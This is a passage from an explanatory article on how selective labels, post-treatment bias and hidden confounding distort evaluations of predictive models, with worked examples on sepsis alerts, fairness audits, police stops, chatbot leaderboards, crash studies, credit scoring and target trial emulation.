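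Matching the times had the opposite effect on an AUROC based on a single score six hours before onset, lowering it by 0.14 in the Boston data. Without matching, the score for patients without sepsis came from near the end of their stay, when they were usually stable and easy to recognise as healthy. The Epic model's 0.47 may therefore be somewhat too low, but a modest correction would still leave it far below the 0.87 for all scores.

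Successful treatment is a less likely explanation for the low scores. Kamran and colleagues note that an earlier study found similar performance after excluding hospital stays in which alerts could have influenced doctors. Their own cut-offs rely on orders as a sign of suspicion, but doctors may order a lactate test or a blood culture for other reasons.

### Adjusting for consequences of group membership

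Fairness audits can go wrong in a similar way when analysts adjust for something that group membership has affected. Suppose a model chooses patients for extra care from two equally ill groups, A and B. It picks 60% of people with high past medical spending and 20% of the rest. Because people in Group B have found it harder to see a doctor, only 30% of them have high spending, compared with 70% of Group A. The model therefore picks 48% of Group A and 32% of Group B, but an auditor who adjusts for spending finds no gap.

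Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this included-variable bias in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*. Leaving out a legitimate factor causes the reverse error. If more of Group A were severely ill, a model that selected people only by severity of illness would select more of Group A, and an auditor without data on illness could mistake this for bias.

Their remedy is to adjust for risk alone. Analysts first use all the available variables to estimate the quantity that should determine the decision, which in the example above is each patient's need for care. They then compare people with equal estimated need, without adjusting further for any other variable. Past spending may help them estimate need, but they cannot use it to justify a gap between equally ill people. Finally, they calculate how far the result could change if unrecorded factors had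 distorted the estimates.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that standard tests of discrimination could be misleading. The method requires accurate risk estimates for each group and a decision with a clear, measurable aim. If the auditor estimated need from future spending, the same unequal access would distort the estimate. Selective labels are also a problem, because police find weapons mostly on people they search.

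### Police records that contain only stops

Sometimes an adjustment is built into the data set before the auditor begins. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) examines attempts to measure racial bias in police use of force from records of stops. If race affects whom the police stop, an analysis of stops selects on a consequence of race. The invented figures below show how this can hide discrimination.

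| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the police encounter | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Serious stops with force | 20 | 26 |
| Stops for minor reasons | 0 | 200 |
| Minor stops with force | 0 | 4 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 10% |
| Force per encounter | 2% | 3% |

The police use force more often against Black people than against white people, both in serious stops and per encounter. They appear to use it half as often because the records contain only the stops. These include 200 minor stops of Black people that would not have happened if the people had been white. Such stops seldom lead to force, so they lower the average rate. A stop is a mediator between race and force. It is also a collider, because race and the seriousness of a person's behaviour both influence it, and that seriousness also influences the use of force.

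Knox and colleagues show that the usual comparison can understate discrimination or hide it completely. They also show that, without strong assumptions, researchers cannot determine its size from the records, even among people the police stopped.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. They argue that whether a stop or an arrest comes after the "treatment" depends on the estimand. If researchers want to know whether prosecutors treat arrested people differently because of their race, the treatment is the race that the prosecutor perceives when reading the file. The arrest has already happened by then, so comparing arrested people does not select on a consequence of that perception. Their main condition, which they call subset ignorability, is that among arrested people whose files contain the same relevant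 details, race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide for a given perceived race.

The condition can fail because of earlier discrimination. Suppose prosecutors charge 80% of people in strong cases and 30% in weak ones, regardless of race. The police arrest white people only in strong cases, but half of the Black people they arrest are in weak ones. Prosecutors then charge 80% of the white people and 55% of the Black people. Researchers who can see the strength of each case will correctly find that the prosecutors treat equal cases equally, but to researchers who cannot, the prosecutors will seem lenient towards Black people.

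Both arguments can be right, because they concern different quantities. Arrest files that include all the evidence may be enough to test a prosecutor, or a model that recommends charges, for bias at the charging stage, but they cannot be used to measure the total effect of race from the first encounter with the police onwards. Subset ignorability is also harder to defend when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, often within seconds and for reasons that the report may omit.

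### Style control on chatbot leaderboards

The choice between a total effect and part of it also arises in rankings of language models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers. In *Does style matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who helped to run the site, added style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

log odds that model A beats model B = strength of A − strength of B + effect of the difference in style.

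The measures of style were the length of an answer and how many headings, lists and bold passages it contained. Length had the largest effect. Adjusting for style lowered small models such as GPT-4o mini in the ranking and raised others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Style depends on which model wrote the answer, so it is a mediator between the model and the vote. Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of votes against it, which is a log odds of 0.41. If the regression estimates that the extra length adds 0.50 to A's log odds, the adjusted log odds are −0.09, and we would expect A to win 48% of votes between answers of equal length. The 60% is relevant to someone who will read the answers as the models write them, while the 48% is more useful to a company that will impose its own length and format.

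The second figure also assumes that none of the apparent effect of length comes from better content. A longer answer may contain more useful information, which the style variables do not measure. If half of the apparent effect came from better content, the proper adjustment would be 0.25, and A would still win 54% of the votes. The regression cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the content that comes with it. An experiment that varied the length or formatting while keeping the content the same would separate them better.

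### Studies that contain only crashes

Every case in a study of crashes is in the data because a crash occurred. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. They reported that vehicles with automated driving were less likely to crash in most situations, but that their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. Crash records alone do not show how many miles either kind of vehicle drove in each situation.

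An invented example shows why such a figure is not a ratio of crash rates.

| | Automated: miles | Automated: crashes | Human: miles | Human: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 3 million | 6 | 10 million | 40 |
| Other times | 7 million | 7 | 90 million | 180 |

The automated cars crash half as often per mile as the human drivers at both times of day. But 6 of their 13 crashes happen at dawn or dusk, compared with 40 of the human drivers' 220. The odds ratio is (6 ÷ 7) ÷ (40 ÷ 180) = 3.9, only because the automated cars do a larger share of their driving at those times.

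The problem would remain even if automated and human-driven cars drove the same mix of hours. Suppose automation cut crashes by 25% at dawn or dusk and by 75% at other times. The odds ratio would be 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, although the automated cars were safer throughout. Doubling all the automated cars' crash rates would leave the odds ratio at 3. Matching crashes on weather or road type makes the crashes more alike but does not add data on trips that ended safely.

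A case-control study can estimate relative crash rates if its controls are a sample of ordinary driving. Without such a sample, researchers sometimes use crashes in which a car was hit by another as a rough measure of how much it drove. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often, so this method gives 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, an 85% reduction in rear-ending others relative to being rear-ended. The estimate would be too favourable if the cars' own braking caused others to hit them.

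### Models that determine which labels come back

A deployed model can change people's outcomes and also determine which of those outcomes its developers see. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced a theory of the first effect, called performative prediction, in 2020. They consider developers who repeatedly retrain a model on the data that its last version produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining would leave it unchanged, because it already fits the data that result from its own use.

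Suppose a group's untreated risk is 60%, and doctors' efforts lower it by half the predicted risk, in percentage points. A prediction of 60% then leads to an actual risk of 30%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 30%, doctors do less, and the risk rises to 45%. Further retraining gives risks of 37.5% and then 41.25%, and the prediction and the actual risk both settle at 40%. The model is then perfectly calibrated on its own data, but its prediction is below the untreated risk and may not lead to the best care.

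Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε is how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β is how strongly the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

The proof assumes that developers see everyone's outcome, but a bank sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on accepted applicants alone can lead to a model as far from the right one as any permitted model can be, even if the model does not affect anyone's behaviour.

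In their example, every applicant would repay. A tenth of them are type A and the rest are type B, and the model has a single adjustable number, which can't be negative. If the model is trained on every applicant's outcome, the best value is zero, and the bank accepts everyone. If the number starts out positive, the bank accepts only type A. These applicants all repay, so retraining on their outcomes pushes the number to its maximum, and the model predicts an even higher risk for the other 90%. Its record on accepted applicants looks perfect. A more flexible model could learn that both types repay, so the example shows how bad the error can be but not how common it is.

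The remedy proposed by Valdrighi and colleagues uses the rejected applicants' recorded traits and assumes that the chance of repayment changes by at most L for each unit of difference in those traits. If L is 0.15 and 70% of accepted applicants with certain traits repay, the share among rejected applicants one unit away must be between 55% and 85%. The method then trains the model to minimize a pessimistic estimate of the loss within these limits. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the resulting model stays within a fixed distance of the stable model, and that this distance is smaller when the limits are narrower.

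They tested the method in a lending simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The method came closer to the stable model than any other practical method they tried. Another method reused data from earlier rounds, but this hardly helped because the bank still lacked outcomes for the people it rejected.

The main experiments assumed that L was known. When the bank accepts only applicants above a fixed score, nobody can learn L from the accepted applicants, so in a further experiment the researchers estimated it from a small group accepted at random. Surprisingly, using half the true value of L brought the model closer to the stable one (a distance of 0.16 instead of 0.21), but the limits are then no longer guaranteed. The average loss was 0.336 in every case, so these differences had little effect on prediction quality.

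## Weighting, bounds and randomisation when a cause of bias is unmeasured

An evaluator who is missing some outcomes can fill the gap with assumptions or new data. Weighting and outcome models need the strongest assumption, that the records contain everything that links an outcome to its chance of being recorded. Bounds need a weaker assumption but give a range instead of a single figure. Randomisation replaces the assumption with a known probability, because the evaluator sets each person's chance of getting an alert or a tool, but some people then have to go without one.

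### Weighting and outcome models

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 1,000 patients have a disease, but doctors test only half of them.

| | Chest pain | No chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Patients tested | 400 | 100 |
| Tested patients who are ill | 160 | 10 |
| All patients who are ill | 200 | 50 |

Among tested patients, 34% are ill, compared with 25% of all patients. Inverse probability weighting gives the correct total of 160 ÷ 0.8 + 10 ÷ 0.2 = 250 ill patients. An outcome model, like the Begg–Greenes correction, applies the risks among tested patients (40% with chest pain and 10% without) to everyone, which also gives 200 + 50 = 250.

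Both methods require that testing is unrelated to illness among patients with the same recorded traits, and that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. If doctors never tested patients without chest pain, an outcome model could only extrapolate their risk from patients with chest pain.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods:

estimated rate = average over all patients of [μ(x) + (D ÷ s(x)) × (y − μ(x))].

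Here μ(x) is the outcome model's prediction for a patient with recorded traits x, s(x) is the estimated chance that the patient is tested, y is the outcome, and D is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest. The formula starts with the outcome model's predictions and corrects them using the weighted errors among tested patients.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 34% for everyone, but the estimated chances of being tested are right. Among tested patients with chest pain, 24 more are ill than predicted, and dividing by their 0.8 chance of a test gives 30. Among tested patients without pain, 24 fewer are ill than predicted, and dividing by their 0.2 chance gives −120. The correction is therefore −90 in 1,000, or −9 points, which lowers the estimate to 25%. Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the analyst wrongly gives everyone a 50% chance of a test. The prediction errors sum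 to zero in each group, so the estimate is still 25% despite the wrong weights. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 34%.

The error in the estimate is the average of

(error in predicted risk) × (error in testing chance) ÷ (estimated testing chance).

It is zero if either model is right, and small if both are nearly right. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) proves similar results for many performance measures. To estimate sensitivity, for example, an analyst can use the formula to estimate the share of patients who are both ill and flagged and the share who are ill, then divide the first by the second.

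The doubly robust formula protects against a badly fitted model but not against a missing variable, because both of its models use the same recorded traits. Suppose doctors pick the 100 patients without chest pain who look most unwell, and 30 of them are ill instead of 10. Weighting then gives 200 + 150 = 350 ill patients, and the outcome model and the doubly robust formula give the same number. The true number is still 250, so the agreement between the three methods is not evidence that they are right.

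### Five kinds of missing outcome

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a perfectly calibrated model, then hid some of the outcomes in five ways. The table shows the model's apparent performance without correction. Hard cases are those with a predicted risk near 50%.

| Recorded outcomes | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC | Calibration |
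|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases (true performance) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| All negative cases, half of the positive ones | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Predicted risks look too high |
| All positive cases, half of the negative ones | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Predicted risks look too low |

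Weighting recovered the true values in every version, but the researchers had set the chances of selection themselves and used those exact chances as weights. In the last two versions, the chance of selection depends on the outcome, which an analyst would not know for the hidden cases.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 50 are ill, but the data include outcomes for all the healthy patients and only half of the ill ones. An analyst sees 75 outcomes for 100 patients, so each gets a weight of 100/75, or about 1.33. The weighted estimate is 33 ill patients instead of 50, because ill and healthy patients get the same weight. Weighting would therefore fail here in practice, although it succeeded in the simulation.

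### Withholding a few alerts at random

Corbin and colleagues studied a model whose use changes which outcomes are available to evaluate it. Doctors order many blood tests with predictable results, so a hospital could suggest cancelling an order when a model predicts the result with near certainty. If doctors follow the advice, the remaining results come mostly from tests that the model could not predict confidently.

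The researchers trained models to predict abnormal haematocrit, troponin I and sodium results from Stanford patients' records. They then simulated the alerts on 10,000 orders from 2020 for each test. The AUROC calculated from the remaining results was up to 20% too low, so a hospital could have scrapped a model that was working as intended.

Doctors probably override some alerts for reasons missing from the records, such as a patient's appearance, so weighting those cases by how often doctors override alerts may not remove the bias. Corbin and colleagues instead propose that the software withhold a small share of alerts at random. If the share is 5%, each result from a withheld alert counts as 20, and each result from an order that would never have triggered an alert counts as 1. The evaluators discard results from overridden alerts, so every remaining case had a known chance of being observed.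 In the simulation, the weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold and withholding rate.

The main statistical drawback is lower precision. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 orders would trigger an alert, and the model is right about 90% of them. Withholding 5% of the alerts gives 300 results and a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 60 results and 3.9 points at 1%, and 3,000 results and 0.5 points at 50%. The rate can vary between orders as long as it is known and never zero. A hospital could withhold a larger share of alerts for one kind of patient than for another and weight each group accordingly.

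Whether it is ethical to withhold an alert depends on what the alert is for. If it concerns a blood test, withholding it means the patient has a test the doctor had already ordered. Withholding a warning about a dangerous illness is more serious. If treatment after an alert lowers a patient's risk from 60% to 30%, withholding 5% of 1,000 alerts leads to 15 additional illnesses. Withholding alerts is hard to defend once a hospital knows they help this much, but a hospital that does not know whether its alerts help may be exposing all its patients to a useless or harmful system.

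Researchers have withheld warnings of this kind. Critical Care Reviews describes a randomised trial of electronic sepsis alerts covering 60,055 patients, in which the alert ran silently on the control wards. Wards switched to visible alerts in stages (a stepped-wedge design), which can give every ward the alert by the end.

Withholding alerts at random also helps with the post-treatment bias that makes correct predictions look wrong. Flagged patients whose alerts the software withheld receive usual care, so their outcomes can be used to measure the model's positive predictive value without the alerts' effect on treatment.

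### Bounds on a rate and on sensitivity

If nobody can randomise and the records may omit an important variable, an evaluator can still use partial identification, which means calculating what the data rule out.

Suppose 40% of cases lack outcomes and the event rate is 10% among the rest. The cases with outcomes contribute 0.6 × 10% = 6 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate must therefore lie between 6%, if none of the cases without outcomes had the event, and 6% + 40% = 46%, if all of them did. The distance between these bounds equals the share of missing outcomes, so a larger data set with the same share missing would not bring them closer.

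Bounds on sensitivity can be even wider, because the missing outcomes affect both the number of events the model detected and the total number of events. The figures below describe 1,000 such cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a recorded outcome | 120 | 480 |
| Events among them | 42 | 18 |
| Cases without a recorded outcome | 80 | 320 |

Among recorded cases, the sensitivity is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%. If all 80 missing flagged cases had the event and none of the 320 missing unflagged cases did, the sensitivity is 122 ÷ 140 = 87%, the best case for the model. If the reverse is true, it is 42 ÷ 380 = 11%, the worst case. These bounds require no assumptions about the missing cases, but they are too wide to guide most decisions.

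Rambachan and colleagues narrow such bounds by limiting how much unobserved cases may differ from observed ones with the same traits. For cases with traits x,

overall rate = observed rate + share unobserved × δ(x),

where δ(x) is the event rate among unobserved cases minus the rate among observed ones. Assuming that δ(x) is zero amounts to assuming that there is no hidden confounder. Allowing any possible value gives the widest bounds.

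Between these extremes, an evaluator might assume that missing cases are between one and two times as likely to have the event as similar recorded cases. In the example, the overall rate then lies between 10% and 14%. There are 28 to 56 missing events among flagged cases and 12 to 24 among unflagged ones. The sensitivity is therefore between 70 ÷ 112 = 62.5% and 98 ÷ 128 = 77%.

The evaluator cannot learn the right limit from the data, so has to defend it with outside knowledge. Rambachan and colleagues show how to derive a limit from other evidence, including the assignment of cases to different judges and a related outcome that is known for everyone. Suppose 8% of the people a bank turned down for a loan defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. Suppose also that, among people who got a loan, only 3% defaulted on one of the two debts but not the other. If the two outcomes differ equally often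 among the people turned down, between 5% and 11% of them would have defaulted on the loan.

### An Australian bank's credit score

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The bank rejected some of the other applicants, and the rest turned down its offer, perhaps because a competitor made a better one.

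The researchers trained a simple credit score on funded loans. If funded and unfunded applicants with the same records were equally likely to default, the score's AUROC would be 0.637. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. This whole range is better than chance, but it is wide enough to make it hard to choose between this score and a competitor.

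The researchers also tested whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Assuming no hidden differences, its error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. They then raised the limit on these differences until the bounds for the two groups overlapped, at 1.69. Anyone arguing that the gap might not exist would therefore have to believe that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

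A gap in error that withstands hidden confounding may still come from different default rates in the two groups. The paper calls these errors mean squared errors, but they look like root mean squared errors. If 2% of applicants default, predicting 2% for everybody gives a mean squared error of 0.02 and a root mean squared error of 0.14. If the reported figures are root mean squared errors, default rates of about 2.9% and 1.9% in the two groups would produce most of the gap. The score ranked applicants about equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.616 for the poorer group and 0.603 for the richer one, which also suggests that the gap comes mostly from how common default is.

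To calculate the bounds, the researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as similar funded ones, but those who left for a better offer may have been less likely to default. The method also multiplies the default rate of similar funded applicants, so it needs some funded applicants of every kind.

### Comparing two rules without knowing how accurate either is

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether another rule would be better than the current one. Under US employment law, for example, a selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies this comparison when some outcomes are missing for unknown reasons.

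They describe each rule by three numbers: its error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' selection rates. A rule is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if no other rule improves one of these numbers without worsening another. Missing outcomes make both error rates uncertain, so an evaluator seems to need to check every possible way of filling in those outcomes.

Liu and colleagues prove that the evaluator needs to check only one way of filling in the missing outcomes, which is to assume that the existing rule's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing. This is the hardest case for any challenger, so a challenger that reduces both groups' errors under this assumption also does so for every other pattern of missing outcomes.

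Suppose an existing rule and an alternative disagree about 200 of the 1,000 people in a group. Among the 150 of these whose outcomes are known, the alternative is right about 110 and the existing rule about 40. Even if the existing rule is right about all the other 50, the alternative makes 110 − 40 − 50 = 20 fewer errors, an improvement of 2 percentage points. If the alternative is right about all 50, it makes 120 fewer. Missing outcomes among the 800 people on whom the rules agree do not affect this difference, because both rules are right or both are wrong about each person.

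If the existing rule fails the test, the method constructs a single alternative rule that reduces errors in both groups by a guaranteed amount without widening the gap in selection rates. No other rule that is at least as fair can guarantee a larger improvement for both groups. The alternative rule does not use group membership as an input.

Liu and colleagues allow any reason for the missing outcomes, but their result covers only yes-or-no outcomes, simple error rates and equal selection rates. It also requires some recorded cases with each outcome for every combination of traits. They have not yet applied it to real data. A rule that passes the test could still be inferior, because the test shows only that some pattern of missing outcomes would put the rule on the frontier.

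### A coin-flip sepsis alert

A negative control is a test for an effect that cannot exist. If an analysis finds one anyway, something in the method or the data is producing false effects.

Nemati and colleagues used this idea to challenge an evaluation of TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns hospital staff about sepsis. The evaluation covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, staff confirmation of an alert within three hours was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (interval 1.7 to 5.1) after adjustment. But staff chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and doctors who already suspected sepsis might have both confirmed the alert and started treatment sooner, whether or not the alert gave them any new information.

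Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues replaced the alert with simulated coin flips in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (2022). They flipped the coin repeatedly from the time each emergency patient arrived and recorded an "alert" at the first head. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a blood lactate result above 1 mmol/L into a "prompt response" group and everyone else into a comparison group. Doctors order lactate tests when they suspect sepsis. The table shows deaths in hospital.

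| | Prompt response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First health system | 22 of 658 (3.3%) | 176 of 2,745 (6.4%) |
| Second health system | 58 of 1,614 (3.6%) | 303 of 5,942 (5.1%) |

The researchers added the coin flips to old records, so the flips could not have prevented any deaths. Yet the difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and severity, and disappeared only after adjustment for whether a lactate result existed.

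The coin-flip test shows that the design can produce a false benefit, but not that it did so for TREWS. Nemati and colleagues built the link between lactate tests and prompt response into their groups, so everyone in the prompt group had a lactate result. In *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) reply that real staff did not behave this way. Doctors had ordered a lactate test before the alert for 73.6% of the patients with prompt confirmation and 64.6% of the others.

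Adams and colleagues also repeated their analysis, adjusting for earlier orders of lactate tests, blood cultures and fluids, the time of day, and how busy the unit was. The reduction in deaths shrank from 3.3 to 2.7 points (interval 1.1 to 4.5).

A rough calculation shows how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain what is left. If the factor lowers the death rate by the same amount in everyone,

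false effect = difference between the groups in how common the factor is × its effect on the death rate.

The largest imbalance among the earlier orders was for blood cultures, at 70.1% and 51.4% in the two groups. A hidden factor with the same imbalance would have to lower the death rate by about 15 points to explain the whole 2.7-point difference. That is implausible, because the adjusted results imply a death rate of only about 18% without prompt confirmation. A factor present in 90% of one group and 50% of the other would need an effect of about 7 points, which is more plausible for something like a doctor's firm suspicion of sepsis. The added adjustments therefore weaken the criticism but don't settle it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rated the study at serious risk of confounding because prompt response may depend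 on how ill patients look and how well staffed the shift is.

A closer negative control would use records from before staff could see the alerts. Analysts could calculate when TREWS would have fired, then compare deaths among patients whom doctors assessed within three hours of that moment with deaths among the others. The alert could not have caused any difference between the two groups.

Both sides had commercial interests. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a start-up, Healcisio, and Saria is affiliated with the company Bayesian Health.

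### Writing down the trial

Part of the dispute over TREWS is about what the study compared. Target trial emulation addresses this question. Labrecque and Swanson (2017), in *Target trial emulation*, define the method as applying the design principles of randomised trials to observational data. Analysts first write the protocol of the trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow.

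*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends specifying both an AI tool's model and the clinical action the tool triggers. The protocol also specifies who is eligible, the strategies compared, the start of follow-up (time zero), the outcome, the estimand and the analysis. The table shows the trial that a hospital might want when deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert, alongside the comparison made in the TREWS study.

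| | Trial of a sepsis alert | TREWS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Everyone whose score passes the threshold | Patients with an alert before antibiotics who proved to have sepsis |
| Strategies | Show the alert or keep it silent | Confirm the alert within three hours or not |
| Assignment | By lot | By how staff responded |
| Time zero | When the score passes the threshold | When the alert fires, up to three hours before the patient's group is known |
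| Outcome | Deaths among all eligible patients | Deaths among those with sepsis |

The table shows several problems that more adjustment would not fix. The TREWS comparison has no group without alerts, so it cannot measure the effect of having the system. It also selects patients by a diagnosis that nobody could be sure of when the alert fired. If a prompt response prevented sepsis in some patients, the study would leave them out, even though they benefited most. A patient who died an hour after an alert, before anyone had confirmed it, would make slow confirmation look worse, even if staff had been about to respond.

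An emulation could avoid these faults by including every patient with an alert, starting follow-up at three hours for everyone still alive, and taking a comparison group from hospitals or periods without alerts. Time zero also matters to the coin-flip dispute. Adams and colleagues argue that arrival at the emergency department is a poor starting point because there may be too little information to act on at that point.

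The remaining faults come from the assignment. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. Researchers at Oxford's Nuffield Department of Women's & Reproductive Health reported in 2026 that causal models that worked in clean simulations failed on real health records. Their supervising author, Shishir Rao, explained that computation cannot recover information that was never recorded.

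### Checking observational estimates with trials

AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into draft notes, have both kinds of evidence. *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts among healthcare professionals* reports that, in a non-randomised study at Stanford, doctors had a lower task load and less burnout when they used the scribe DAX Copilot. Such a study could mislead if keen doctors volunteer first, or if they join when their workload is unusually bad and would have improved anyway.

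A later trial randomised 238 doctors in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, the rival scribe Nabla, or their usual way of working. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX Copilot and 31.7 points with Nabla on the Physician Task Load scale. The trial supports the direction of the earlier finding about task load. The evidence on documentation time is less conclusive. The same review's pooled estimate was a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

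The trial also doesn't remove one source of bias, because doctors know whether they have a scribe and report their own workload. This bias is a bigger problem in before–after studies. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this 13-point fall would have happened without the scribes.

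A comparison group can change the conclusion even without randomisation. In a difference-in-differences analysis, researchers subtract the change in places without the tool from the change in places with it. If deaths fall from 10% to 8% on wards with a new alert and from 10% to 8.5% on wards without it, the estimated effect is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points rather than 2. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which the simple before–after comparison suggested fewer deaths, but the estimate that used control units was imprecise and compatible with no effect.

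COMPOSER is a sepsis model from the San Diego group that criticised TREWS. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares the 705 days before the model was introduced with the 145 days after, and estimates that sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 3.5). This before-and-after comparison avoids sorting patients by how quickly doctors responded. But it relies on a statistical forecast of what would have happened without the model, and another change in the hospital at the same time could have contributed to the fall. A randomised trial of the same model would remove that uncertainty.

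In colonoscopy the order was reversed, with trials before observational data. Randomised trials had already found that software that highlights suspected growths on the screen raised the detection of adenomas, which can become cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports on a large US study of health records that again found more adenomas. The study also found nearly half the earlier rate of interval cancers, which appear between one colonoscopy and the next scheduled one.

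The trials make the first result more credible but do not confirm the second. Finding more adenomas could prevent cancers, but the comparison is with earlier practice, and preparation, equipment or staff may also have improved since then. Patients examined recently have also had less time to develop an interval cancer, so the analysis has to compare equal periods of follow-up.

Alternating periods with and without a tool can sometimes separate its effect from such trends without a full trial. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, several centres alternated between two weeks with the GI Genius software and two weeks without it. The rules for referring patients stayed the same, so the two sets of weeks should have had similar patients. This design is weaker than randomisation because staff know the schedule and could postpone a difficult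 case, but a gradual improvement in practice would affect both sets of weeks almost equally.

Randomisation can also separate a tool's effect from that of the accompanying training. HealthDay's *Clinical decision support system does not improve CKD outcomes* (2026) describes a trial by Zheng and colleagues of decision-support software for chronic kidney disease, with 3,390 patients in 30 primary care centres in the first phase. Kidney specialists trained the staff in both groups of centres, and the software brought no further improvement in doctors' behaviour or patients' outcomes. If the training helped, its benefit would have appeared to come from the software in a before–after study at the centres that used it.
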